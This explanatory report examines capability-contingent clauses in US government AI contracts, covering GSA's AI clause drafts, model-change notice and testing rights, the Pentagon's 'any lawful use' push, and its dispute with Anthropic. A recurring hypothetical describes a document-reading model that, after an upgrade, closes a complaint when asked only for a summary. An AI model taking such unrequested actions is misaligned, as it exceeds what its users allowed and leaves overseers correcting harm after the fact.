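# Capability-contingent clauses in government AI procurement contracts

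## What is a capability-contingent clause, and why would a government want one?

A capability-contingent clause is a contract term that takes effect when an AI model reaches a stated ability or test result. For instance, a contract might let government staff use a model freely for research, but require an official to approve each step once tests show that the model can operate computers by itself. The clause could change which uses the contract permits, how closely people must supervise the model, or whether the two sides have to renegotiate. No published government contract appears to contain a complete capability-contingent clause, though some contain parts of one.

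One reason a government might want such a clause is that AI contracts last for years, while developers replace their models every few months. Rules that suited the model at signing may be too loose or too strict for the one the vendor supplies two years later.

### Who buys, who sells and who stands between them

In the United States, the buyer is a federal agency. Its contracting officer has the legal authority to sign, change and end the contract, and the people who use the model every day generally do not. The company that signs with the agency is the prime contractor, and it often isn't the company that made the model. A developer such as OpenAI trains the model, and an integrator builds it into the software that agency staff use. One company can fill more than one of these roles. The agency's contract binds the prime contractor, so a separate developer takes on a duty only if the prime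 contractor writes it into the subcontract, which procurement lawyers call flow-down.

The Pentagon's purchases of Claude, a family of models from the developer Anthropic, involved several of these layers. Anthropic signed an agreement directly with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office in July 2025. By then the software company Palantir had integrated Claude into work on classified networks, and Amazon Web Services supplied the infrastructure for the custom "Claude Gov" models. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, observes that in such arrangements the developer's direct agreement may not fully determine how the military uses the model, because a separate commercial agreement between the integrator and the developer can govern that use. A capability-contingent clause in the wrong layer would bind a company that can't test or change the model.

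Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main US purchasing rulebook, which supplies standard clauses and a default process for resolving disputes. The Defense Department adds its own supplement, the DFARS. Most FAR rules do not apply to other transaction agreements, and Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* describes the prototype version as a flexible but legally binding way to fund research and new technology. The parties negotiate most of the terms themselves, which gives them more room to include an unusual clause but leaves them fewer default rules to rely on if the agreement doesn't address an issue.

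How much an agency can negotiate also depends on what it buys. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses*, a guide for public buyers, advises agencies buying off the shelf to check how far the vendor's standard license meets their needs. An agency that pays for a customized product can write its own requirements into the contract.

### A contract for reading documents

In a hypothetical case, a federal agency signs a three-year contract under the FAR for a model that helps its analysts read documents. An analyst uploads a file, and the model returns a summary, a translation or the passages relevant to a question. It cannot open another program, send a message or change a record. The agency's rules fit that product. Analysts may upload any unclassified file, and they must check each summary against the original before relying on it. The prime contractor is an integrator that has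 built the model into the agency's document system. A separate developer runs the model in its own cloud.

In the second year, the developer retires the model and offers a successor. The contract's technology refresh clause lets the contractor replace aging technology with newer versions, so the integrator swaps in the new model at the same price. The successor reads documents better, and it can also operate computer systems for hours, opening applications, filling out forms and sending e-mail without anyone approving the steps. An analyst then asks for a summary of a complaint, and the model, which is now connected to the case system, writes the summary and also closes the complaint.

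Nobody has clearly broken the contract. The agency ordered a document analysis service and is getting one.

Models that can operate a computer are already on sale. In the launch table of Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the best model scored 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, a test of this skill. Customers also don't control when a model is available. Anthropic suspended access to an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, after its launch in June 2026, apologized to customers for the disruption, and later restored access.

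### The five parts of the clause

A clause covering this successor would need a trigger, a measurement, a judge, a consequence, and a default for when the parties disagree. The terms below are illustrative and do not come from a real contract.

The trigger is the event or finding that brings the clause into effect. Here it could be a finding that a model offered under the contract completes at least half of a set of office tasks on a computer with no human help. "At least half" is the capability threshold, the level of ability at which different rules apply. The trigger has to name the ability because models do not improve evenly. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organization Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics part of the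 index, but its 164 on software engineering was behind the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. A trigger based only on "the most capable model" would therefore apply to a different product depending on the subject.

The measurement is the evaluation that produces the finding. It is defined by the tasks, the number of attempts, the tools available, and whether the developer's safeguards are running, which is easy to overlook. Anthropic's launch table gives results for its newest models with safeguards on, unless otherwise noted. An agency that wants to know what the successor could do if those safeguards failed needs results with them off.

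The judge decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. The developer knows the model best but may lose business if the answer is yes. An outside evaluator has no such stake but depends on the developer for access. For example, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of not helping competitors. In a contract dispute, redactions like these would prevent one side from checking the verdict.

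The consequence changes. The agency might immediately accept the successor for reading, while the integrator keeps the successor's computer-control functions off until the contracting officer approves them in writing. The two sides might then have sixty days to agree on supervision rules.

The default sets what happens during the sixty days, and afterward if the parties haven't agreed. Under a FAR contract, Tillipman explains, the contractor typically has to keep performing during a dispute and seek relief afterward, usually in money. Other transaction agreements fall outside the Contract Disputes Act, the statute behind that procedure, so their parties have only the dispute terms they wrote themselves. In the example, the default could be that the old model stays in service or, if the developer has already shut it down, that the successor runs with computer control off. Without a default,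 whoever has technical control of the model decides what happens.

All this makes the contract longer. The Open Contracting Partnership advises buyers to keep contracts short and clear, and warns that unrealistic expectations can prolong negotiations or cause them to fail. That is a fair reason to write only one or two such clauses, for abilities that would change the agency's rules, rather than one for every benchmark.

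### Terms that look similar

A fixed use ban forbids using a model for a given purpose from the first day of the contract, whatever the model can do. Anthropic reportedly wanted its Pentagon contracts to ban mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons in this way. A ban works when the parties can foresee the harm and name it. In the document-reading contract, nobody thought to forbid the model from closing complaints, because the model they were buying could not do that.

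A performance warranty sets a minimum standard. For example, the vendor might have to fix the model or pay if it misreads more than 2% of documents. A more capable successor would easily meet that standard, but it could still trigger a capability-contingent clause. Such a clause can take effect because the product does more than the government ordered, even when nobody is at fault.

Some terms respond to changes in law or try to exclude their effect. OpenAI says its 2026 agreement with the Pentagon refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", and Tillipman notes that without the full text the public cannot tell how that freeze would operate. Neither kind of term addresses changes in the model. Even if no statute changed for three years, the developer could supply a model that had learned to act on its own.

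A capability-contingent clause most resembles one that any model update triggers. A draft clause from the General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of civilian agencies, comes near this. It would require contractors to give notice of material changes to an AI system, according to Nextgov's commentary *Why access to AI does not equal federal mission capability*. Notice is easy to administer, since nobody has to test anything. But an update does not always change what a model can do. When Anthropic restored Claude Fable 5, it kept the name and added a new classifier, an automatic filter that runs alongside the model. In Mercor's comparison of the two releases, *Fable 5 is back*, the score for diagnosing software faults from monitoring data dropped from 69.67% to 50.33%. On a broader test of professional work, the model solved 243 of 480 tasks, against 246 before. The restored model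 was much worse for an agency debugging software but not measurably worse for one doing office work, and a clause triggered by any update would treat both agencies alike.

A model can also show new abilities without an update. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download, built working attacks on the Firefox browser. Epoch's researchers could not get the same result against Chrome, but thought that better prompting might be enough. If better prompting is enough, the model can already attack Chrome without being updated.

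### Contracts in years, models in months

The Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic gives a sense of how quickly AI advances relative to the length of a contract. HigherGov, a database of federal awards, lists a two-year term from 15 July 2025 to 14 July 2027. The agreement had a ceiling of $200 million, of which the government committed about $2 million at the start. A dispute over permitted uses ended the relationship in 2026, and DW reported that the Pentagon then left Anthropic out of its deals with other AI companies. The planned term is still useful for comparison, and the table shows it alongside record scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

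| Record-setting model | Release | Time since the agreement began | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro (OpenAI) | June 2025 | one month before | 147.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google DeepMind) | November 2025 | 4 months | 153.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | March 2026 | nearly 8 months | 158.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | June 2026 | nearly 11 months | 162.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | November 2026 | nearly 16 months | 174 |

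That is a rise of about 26 points with eight months of the term still to run. By comparison, the gap between the original GPT-4 of March 2023 and o3-pro is about 21 points. Epoch AI estimates that scores have risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the rise from o3-pro to Fable 5.2 would have been about 20 points, so the latest jump is above trend. A change in scoring method may account for a little of it. Bogaart and colleagues say that the change moved scores by only about one point on average, although GPT-6 Astra, which Lee listed at 166, is listed at 169 in their newsletter. A contract that used an index score would need to specify the edition of the index.

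The contract's length is uncertain, because the Pentagon's award notice estimated that the work would be completed in July 2026. Even in that shorter period, eight models in turn set a new record between August 2025 and June 2026, roughly one every six weeks, and the best score rose 15 points from its level at signing. At the trend rate, the best score would rise 42 points over the hypothetical three-year contract, which is about the difference between the original GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra.

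Other measures show faster progress. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) tracks the length of tasks, measured in human working time, that models can complete half the time. Since 2023 that length has doubled about every 131 days, and at that rate it would grow nearly fiftyfold over a two-year agreement. METR adds that its test set has relatively few tasks the latest models cannot do, so a test chosen at signing may become too easy before the contract ends. Progress may also be accelerating. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an independent group's analysis found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

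These figures don't show that any particular agency's rules have become wrong. Most of a 26-point rise may not matter to someone summarizing complaints. This is a reason to tie the clause to the one ability that matters for the agency's work, rather than reopen the contract whenever a model sets a new record.

If an agency instead buys for a year at a time and renegotiates at each renewal, eight record-setting models could come out before the first renewal, and the analysts will have built their work around the tool by then. According to the Nextgov commentary, by a consultant who advises federal agencies on adopting AI, questions about what happens when the model, provider or terms change tend to come up late, often after a pilot has shown promise. Agreeing on a clause at signing requires both sides to address those questions while they can still walk away.

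### Tighter rules and looser ones

A capability-contingent clause can tighten or loosen the restrictions on a model. The Firefox test is the sort of finding that would justify tightening them. GLM 5.3 compromised six recent versions of the browser for about $1,000 each, without human input, by working backward from security fixes that had not yet reached users. An agency that buys such a model to read documents also brings that ability to exploit software onto its network. A tightening clause could require the agency to cut the model's connections to other systems, or have a person approve each action, as soon as an agreed test showed that level of ability.

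The clause can loosen the rule that analysts must check every summary. If the successor makes fewer mistakes than the agency's own staff on two thousand of the agency's files, the clause could let analysts check one summary in twenty. Without the clause, the full check stays in the contract until somebody amends it, and the agency keeps paying for a precaution it no longer needs. More likely, the analysts quietly stop checking, which is worse because nobody has decided to relax the rule.

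Danger and reliability also require different evidence. A single success can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but showing that it is reliable takes many trials on the actual job. A high general score is a poor substitute for those trials. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. A clause that relaxed supervision at an index score of 170 would have relaxed it for Fable 5.2, even though that model fell short of Epoch's standard.

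A single successor model can trigger both kinds of change on the same day. The one in the invented example reads more accurately, which is a reason for fewer checks on its summaries, but it can also act on its own, which is a reason for new controls on everything else. Rating the model only as "safer" or "more dangerous" would get one of those changes wrong.

The condition for loosening a rule could also depend on the overseers' abilities rather than the model's. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits on their models and cross each one only when their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior has reached a milestone. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, took up the idea for Anthropic in December. Companies would make these commitments individually, with no government buyer involved,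 but an agency could write a similar clause that lets the successor model act on the case system once the agency can log, review and reverse what the model does.

The choice of measure would still need care. The companies' proposal relies partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. Kaplan points out that this loss does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches a model skills such as writing code and solving problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ in whether they can close a complaint by themselves.

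## What do civilian AI contracts say about model changes and tests?

The General Services Administration (GSA) clause that the Nextgov commentary discussed as a draft is GSAR 552.239-7001, part of GSA's supplement to the FAR. GSA announced the final version on September 28, 2026, according to Covington's *Inside Government Contracts*, and it took effect on October 19. The clause gives an agency time to try a replacement model before the old one is withdrawn, notice when a model gets worse, and the right to test a model and to stop using it. None of these rights depends on a model becoming more capable.

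GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, an approved departure from acquisition rules for a whole group of contracts. It remains policy until GSA rescinds it or writes it into regulation through formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contracting officers can also add it to existing contracts at their discretion.

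Civilian agencies often buy commercial AI through GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a government-wide purchasing program. GSA planned to add the clause to the schedule in November. In August, Tillipman (2026) wrote in *The Most Important Phrase in GSA's Revised AI Clause Has No Definition* that the clause could enter contracting programs that handle tens of billions of dollars a year. She expected other agencies to use it as a template.

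The final text applies when an agency buys a product in which a large language model (LLM) is a material feature and handles government data. An alert from the law firm Wiley, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, lists chatbots, agentic systems and LLM-enabled document tools among the products the clause covers. The hypothetical document-reading service would therefore fall under the clause if the agency bought it through GSA.

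### Three versions in seven months

GSA's first draft of *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, published on March 6, 2026, covered all kinds of AI and gave the government a license to use a contractor's system "for any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. It also barred the system from refusing a request because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", though the vendor did not have to retrain the model or change its weights. The Pentagon was pressing for similar freedom in its own contracts.

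Under that license, the agency would not have had to renegotiate when the model improved. If the successor model in the document-reading contract could operate a computer, the agency could have used that ability for any lawful purpose as soon as the model arrived. The developer could not have restricted the ability through a usage policy, because the clause overrode conflicting commercial terms.

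The ban on refusals could also conflict with the draft's requirement that output be truthful. Tillipman (2026), in *The GSA's Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer*, pointed out that vendors program many refusals because they don't trust the model to answer reliably, for instance on medical or legal questions. A contractor that removed those refusals to comply with the ban might violate the truthfulness requirement, and the draft did not settle who would bear the loss if an agency relied on a wrong answer.

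GSA published a much narrower draft in June. It dropped the ban on policy-based refusals, according to Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026). According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), it also narrowed the license so that the government could use the model only for the purposes and scope of work in the contract or order, and only the functions needed to fulfill it.

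The June license somewhat resembles a capability-contingent clause. An agency that had ordered a reading service would have to amend the order before using the successor model to run the case system, so the order wouldn't cover the new ability until both sides agreed. But a license limits what the agency chooses to do with a model, and it does little about a model that closes a complaint when an analyst has asked only for a summary.

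Companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still objected, partly because the clause might exclude open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule. The contractors' association PSC (2026) welcomed the narrower license but wanted a clearer scope and a phased timeline. GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer and made several of the requested changes, but the final clause took effect three weeks after GSA announced it.

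| Term | March draft | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products covered | AI systems of every kind | LLMs that process government data, except in common commercial products or when incidental | Products with an LLM as a material feature, including document tools |
| Companies covered besides the prime contractor | Anyone who provides, operates or licenses the AI system | Four roles: developer, operator, integrator and service provider | Subcontractors that handle government data |
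| Suspending use | Until the contractor fixes performance issues | Until the contractor fixes performance issues | At any time |
| Contractor's liability for decommissioning costs | No cap, and no chance to fix the fault first | Capped, and only after written notice and a failure to fix the fault | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

A GSA spokesperson said the agency had used the feedback to reduce duplicate compliance work, clarify definitions and make the clause more workable for commercial vendors. In Will's *'Hallelujah'* (2026), an analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology called the final terms a significant improvement. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, also saw many improvements, but said several areas could still discourage technology companies from selling to the government.

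### What the White House memoranda added

Some of the clause came from memoranda that the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued to agencies, which pass the requirements on to companies through contracts. M-25-22 covers AI acquisition, and M-25-21 is OMB's main guidance on AI policy. According to Tillipman's March article, both carry out the Advancing American AI Act and tell agencies to maximize their use of American AI products. GSA's first draft turned that preference into a ban on foreign systems and components. The June draft returned to a duty to "maximize" the use of models that US companies develop and run.

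M-26-04, from December 2025, implements an executive order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". According to Crowell & Moring, it imposed documentation and disclosure duties on AI contractors. It also directed agencies to revise their procurement policies. GSA's first two drafts accordingly required models to follow "unbiased AI principles". The final text drops most of that language and requires reasonable efforts to make the model prioritize accuracy and objectivity and acknowledge uncertainty. Tillipman, quoted in the *'Hallelujah'* article, said the changes showed how unworkable the principles had been, "both technically and contractually". A capability threshold would be just as unworkable if it depended on a quality with no agreed measure.

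The duty to supply documents may be the most useful part of this guidance for an agency worried about new abilities. Under the March draft, the contractor had to supply existing documentation on request. This included system cards, in which developers report a model's tests and limitations, and any other information the agency needed for the AI impact assessment that M-25-21 requires. The agency in the example might have learned from a system card that the successor could operate a computer, but only if it had asked for the card.

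The March draft also required the contractor to make commercial efforts, at the government's request, to have its system implement new OMB directives on AI issued during the contract. If OMB had later told agencies to have a person approve every action by a model above a certain test score, this term could have brought that rule into contracts agencies had already signed. However, the directive would have triggered the change, so a model could have passed the score months before the contract changed.

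### Notice and access when a model changes

Paragraph (i) of the final clause requires the contractor to use reasonable efforts to give the agency access to a successor model before discontinuing or replacing the old one, while the old model is still running. The agency gets at least 30 calendar days with a major version and 15 with a minor one, the same periods as in the March draft. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends the structure of paragraph (i) to private buyers as well.

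An agency that has both models at once can run the same files through each and compare the results. If the agency compared only the quality of the summaries, it would conclude that the successor in the example is better. To find out that the successor also closes complaints, the agency would have to connect it to a copy of the case system and watch what it does there.

The words "reasonable efforts" weaken this right. Zava would not read them as a guarantee of access, since a contractor can make a reasonable effort and still fail to deliver. The March wording also did not let the agency refuse the successor, so the contractor could retire the old model on day 31 even if the agency found a serious problem on day 29.

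The distinction between major and minor versions also causes problems. The March draft defined neither term, and developers choose their own version numbers. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 11.5 points higher than Fable 5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is about ten months of progress at the trend rate, but its version number suggests a minor change. A contractor could therefore argue that an agency moving from one to the other was entitled to only 15 days.

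The clause separately requires the contractor to notify the government of a material change to a model that materially increases biased output, weakens safety guardrails or behavioral constraints, or degrades performance or truthfulness. The contractor must give notice within seven calendar days of identifying the change. The notice must describe the purpose of the change, how the contractor evaluated it and the negative effects it found. The duty applies even if the model keeps its name.

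Claude Fable 5 kept its name when it returned, but Mercor found it much worse at diagnosing software faults. An agency that used it for debugging would have had a good case that it was owed notice within seven days, while one that used it for office work probably would not.

Zava notes that the seven days begin when the contractor identifies the change, so this is not advance warning. By then the model may have been running in its new form for weeks. The contractor also makes the first decision about whether a change is material, so a criticism that Tillipman made of the June draft in another context is relevant here.

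She wrote about the June draft's rules on government data, which restricted what vendors could do with records that revealed "government usage context" but did not define the phrase. She observed that a contractor would continuously decide which records were covered inside its own systems, usually before anyone else classified them. The government could ask for existing documents, but the contractor had no duty to record these decisions and might already have reused or deleted the data. The clause also exempted products in which the LLM's role was "incidental" to the main purchase, without defining that word.

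Tillipman proposed three questions to fix the definition: whether the information exists because the government used the system, whether it reveals how the government works, and whether records that reveal little on their own would reveal this when combined. The final clause contains a similar definition, which shows that GSA can turn a vague boundary into one that a contracting officer can apply. The word "material" in the notice duty would benefit from a similarly clear definition. If a software update makes a model slightly worse at translation and much better at operating a computer, the contractor can decide that the translation loss is too small to report, and the agency would then never hear about either change.

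### When another company controls the model

The March draft made the prime contractor responsible for every "Service Provider", meaning any company that directly or indirectly provided, operated or licensed the AI system, even if it was not a subcontractor. The law firm Baker Botts gave the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. That company would be responsible for the compliance of an AI developer whose standard click-through terms it had accepted and could not negotiate.

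Tillipman compared the small contractor and the model's developer to David and Goliath. She also warned that the contractor would be the easiest target under the False Claims Act, even though the developer controlled the model. The act punishes false claims for government money with triple damages and lets whistleblowers bring cases. BSA, a software industry group, likewise objected that contractors have no way to impose duties on the developers above them.

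In the final version, GSA made the duties depend on who handles the data. The clause passes down to subcontractors that work on the LLM and process, transmit or otherwise handle government data. Nvidia had requested something close to this in its comments, arguing that obligations should follow "the data, not the model's authorship". The prime contractor must use best efforts to vet its subcontractors and must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours.

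That rule makes sense for protecting data, but it is less suited to learning what a model can do. Suppose the integrator in the example downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers. The developer never sees a government file, so it does not meet the clause's definition of a subcontractor. It would have no duty under the contract to share what it knows about the model's abilities, even though it may know more than anyone else. When the developer runs the model in its own cloud, as in the original example, it handles the agency's files, and the clause can apply to it.

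The clause also makes an exception for when a third-party provider controls a model's retirement. The contractor must then notify the agency within five business days of hearing about the retirement and make best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it becomes available. The March draft had no such exception.

On September 30, 2026, for example, Anthropic told developers that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, and recommended Sonnet 5.5 as the replacement. An integrator that took all five business days to notify its agency would have done so on October 7, leaving 54 days before the retirement. That is enough for a 30-day evaluation if the integrator has the successor ready. Zava adds that OpenAI planned to shut down its Evals testing service on the same day, so a team that relied on it would have needed a new way to test while changing models.

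The 54 days came from Anthropic's schedule, since the exception sets no minimum notice for the developer. When Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5, customers had no comparable period to test a replacement before losing the model. An integrator could then comply with the clause by notifying the agency within five business days, even though the agency's work had already stopped.

### Government tests and the power to suspend

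The clause also lets the government run automated assessments of the model with its own benchmarks, on the system as the contractor has deployed and configured it for government users. The final text lists bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and "other factors determined by the Government" as subjects for these assessments. The last item seems broad enough to include a test of whether the model can operate a computer.

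Testing the deployed system is useful for that purpose because it shows what the model can do with the agency's own settings and connections, which a developer's published scores do not. But it normally measures the model with the vendor's safeguards running. If the integrator has turned off the successor's computer control, the test may not detect that ability, although a configuration error could restore it the next day. The agency would need another arrangement with the developer to learn about that risk.

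Under the March draft, the contractor "must provide" the tools and interfaces for running these tests, but the final text requires only best efforts. Zava advises buyers to try this access during a pilot, because a demonstration on a separate copy of the model would not show how the production service behaves. An agency also needs its own tests, because without them, he writes, an evaluation window would pass without an evaluation.

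Contractors were more worried about what the government might test for, and how. The March draft let the government keep its methods and test data secret. Tillipman acknowledged that vendors might tailor their models to tests they had seen in full, but she wanted defined criteria and a process for correcting problems. In its comments on the June draft, the trade group ACT asked GSA to describe the benchmarks and lock them in when the parties sign the contract. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told FedScoop that she did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant, and that contractors and the public should be able to understand the requirements. A test of computer control would be easier to describe than a test for such content, but it would still be unclear whether an agency could judge its own tests fairly.

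The government's strongest power is to stop using the model. In the first two drafts, it could suspend use until the contractor had dealt with "performance issues". The final text lets it suspend use "at any time", without having to prove that anything is wrong. This gives contractors less security but makes the power much more useful against an unexpected ability. For example, a model that reads better than its predecessor and also closes complaints has no obvious performance issue, so the contractor could have disputed a suspension under the earlier wording.

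However, the agency in the example wants to keep the reading service and block only the computer control. The clause explicitly lets it suspend use of the LLM, but a partial restriction would depend on the product's settings or the contractor's cooperation. If the old model is no longer available, suspension leaves the analysts with no model to use. The agency also can't use this power to relax a rule. Even if the government's tests showed that the successor made fewer mistakes than the agency's staff, analysts would still have to check as many summaries as before.

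The financial terms don't help an agency much either when a model becomes more capable. If the government terminates for cause, the final clause makes the contractor liable for the cost of decommissioning the system, up to 25% of the value of the affected task or delivery order. But termination for cause requires a failure by the contractor. If the contractor has followed the contract and the model simply becomes more capable than the agency expected, the agency would probably have to pay for the change itself.

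### The document reader under the GSA clause

In the hypothetical contract, the developer first gives notice that it is retiring the old model. The integrator passes the notice on to the agency within five business days and offers access to the successor. This starts an evaluation, as it would for any replacement, even one with no new abilities. The successor passes if the agency tests only its reading.

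The contractor probably never gives the seven-day notice. The new model is more accurate than the old one, so its performance has not declined. The agency might argue that the model's "behavioral constraints" have weakened, since it now takes actions that the old model did not. The contractor can reasonably answer that the old model left complaints open because it had no means of closing them, not because a constraint stopped it. The duty covers the loss of an existing safeguard, and the one the agency needed had never existed.

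The agency is more likely to discover the problem from the system's records. For agentic systems, the final clause requires a summary of intermediate actions and an administrative audit trail, to the extent that the system records them. According to the clause, the summary of actions is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". It could still show that the model closed the complaint after summarizing it, but the agency would find this out only afterwards, and only if someone checked.

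Once the agency knows about a model change, it can suspend the model, ask the integrator to turn off computer control, or leave the contract. The March draft would have made leaving easier by requiring open data formats and tools for exporting the agency's data in a form another system could use. But the clause provides no temporary arrangement while the two sides negotiate, so the agency has to accept the new model as it is, get the contractor to change it, or go without.

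A change in ability without a change in the model gets even less attention. If analysts discover that a different prompt makes the existing model operate other programs, there is no new model to evaluate and no change for the contractor to report. Only the government's own tests could catch the new ability, and only if they included prompts of that kind and the agency repeated them during the contract instead of testing the model once on delivery.

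Agencies could have added the missing terms through paragraph (j) of the March draft, which let the parties revise or supplement several sections when placing an order, including the one on model changes. The document-reading agency could have added a threshold for computer control to that section and required written approval before the contractor turned the function on. Paragraph (j) did not let the parties revise the sections on government tests and suspension, but the agency would have had little need to change them because they already favored it. Tillipman expected most agencies to accept the standard terms rather than negotiate changes. If she is right, most orders placed under GSA's standard clause will lack a capability trigger unless GSA includes one in the clause.

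## How do US defense contracts set the permitted uses of a model?

The published terms mostly define a model's permitted uses by reference to the law. While GSA was removing "any lawful Government purpose" from its civilian clause, the Pentagon was making a similar term its standard position. That term lets the military use a model for anything the law allows, however capable the model becomes. OpenAI has published parts of an agreement that adds limits based on where the model runs and who operates its safeguards. A separate Pentagon directive already makes fielding autonomous weapons depend on testing, but it binds military officials rather than suppliers.

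### The January 2026 strategy memo

On January 9, 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of Defense, which the administration now calls the Department of War. In it, the department treats military AI as a race and accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). Alignment here means how closely a model's behavior matches what people intend.

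Hegseth gave his acquisition chief 180 days, until July 8, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". A usage policy is the developer's list of forbidden uses. Tillipman thinks the second order can reasonably cover technical safeguards too, since a model that refuses a lawful request also limits what the military can do.

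In the memo, Hegseth also told the Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange with vendors to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release, and he made this "a primary procurement criterion" for future purchases. A vendor that wanted two months to test its model on military networks would therefore be at a disadvantage.

In the memo, Hegseth listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate, alongside slow contracting and hiring. He created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The measurements he asked for mainly cover how fast the department deploys a system, how much people use it and whether it helps their missions, and the last two are measured after deployment.

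One test does influence the purchase itself, because "model objectivity" is another primary buying criterion. Hegseth wanted models without "ideological 'tuning'", so the Chief Digital and AI Office had 90 days to create benchmarks for objectivity. A critic quoted in the R Street Institute's *Tech leader* called that deadline unrealistic for "such a fundamentally difficult challenge". The memo set no comparable deadline for finding out what a new model can do that the old one couldn't.

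### What followed the memo

It is unclear whether the Pentagon ever issued the any-lawful-use language as a standard DFARS clause. In early 2026, a law-firm commentary on LexBlog described it as "not yet publicly released". The Pentagon could have written the language into individual agreements without publishing a standard version.

The AI procurement guidance that the Pentagon issued on October 20 deals with truthfulness and ideology. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a memo from John Tenaglia, who heads the Pentagon's contracting policy office, with templates for applying the White House's "unbiased AI principles". The templates cover the documents a vendor must supply and the wording of the solicitation and contract. The principles are mandatory, but each part of the department can adapt the language to its own purchase. Harper does not mention an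 any-lawful-use clause in the guidance.

Someone drafting a capability-contingent clause could use the guidance's suggestion to make the vendor's documentation a formal part of its proposal, so officials would see it before signing. It would also help the drafter to know that, according to an attachment, contractors further from the model's developer will generally have less information to give. An integrator might honestly be unable to report an ability that the developer has already measured.

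The White House policy behind the guidance also shows how an agency can change a contract already in force. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), the White House memo known as M-26-04, says agencies should add the new terms to existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before exercising an option, which is the government's right to extend a contract on terms agreed earlier. An agency could check what the current model can do at the same time, although a dangerous ability might appear many months earlier.

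These terms may not apply to the most sensitive systems. According to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, the White House guidance excludes "national security systems" that the Defense Department manages. The best-known dispute over permitted uses concerned a model on classified networks.

### Why the talks with Anthropic failed

In July 2025, Google, OpenAI and xAI received Pentagon awards with the same ceiling as Anthropic's. The military reportedly used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic asked about the Pentagon's use of the model, according to reporting summarized in the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Officials then worried that the company might refuse to approve some uses and try to restrict the model.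 The Pentagon asked Anthropic and other AI companies to allow their models to be used for "all lawful purposes".

Anthropic was reportedly willing to adapt its usage policy for the Pentagon, but would not allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without further human intervention. According to the company, its Pentagon contracts had never included either use. Anthropic could therefore see itself as defending the existing arrangement, which the department needed to change under Hegseth's memo.

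The dispute was largely about future uses. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Pentagon is not publicly known to use Claude or any other frontier model in autonomous weapons.

The Pentagon's main reason was that a supplier should not be able to veto lawful military operations. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) recounts how its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, argued that the US military's rules could not be left to one company. A defense official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said that responsibility for lawful use lies with the human operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself".

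This argument is serious because officers answer to elected leaders and courts, and a software company does not answer to the public in the same way. A commander also has to know before an operation whether a tool will work. If the developer can decide partway through a mission that it violates company policy, the commander can't safely depend on the model, even if the objection is reasonable. The military's dependence on Claude made the problem worse. According to Toh and Mullins, Claude was the first such model on classified networks, and media reports in 2026 described a struggle to remove it from systems that missions relied on.

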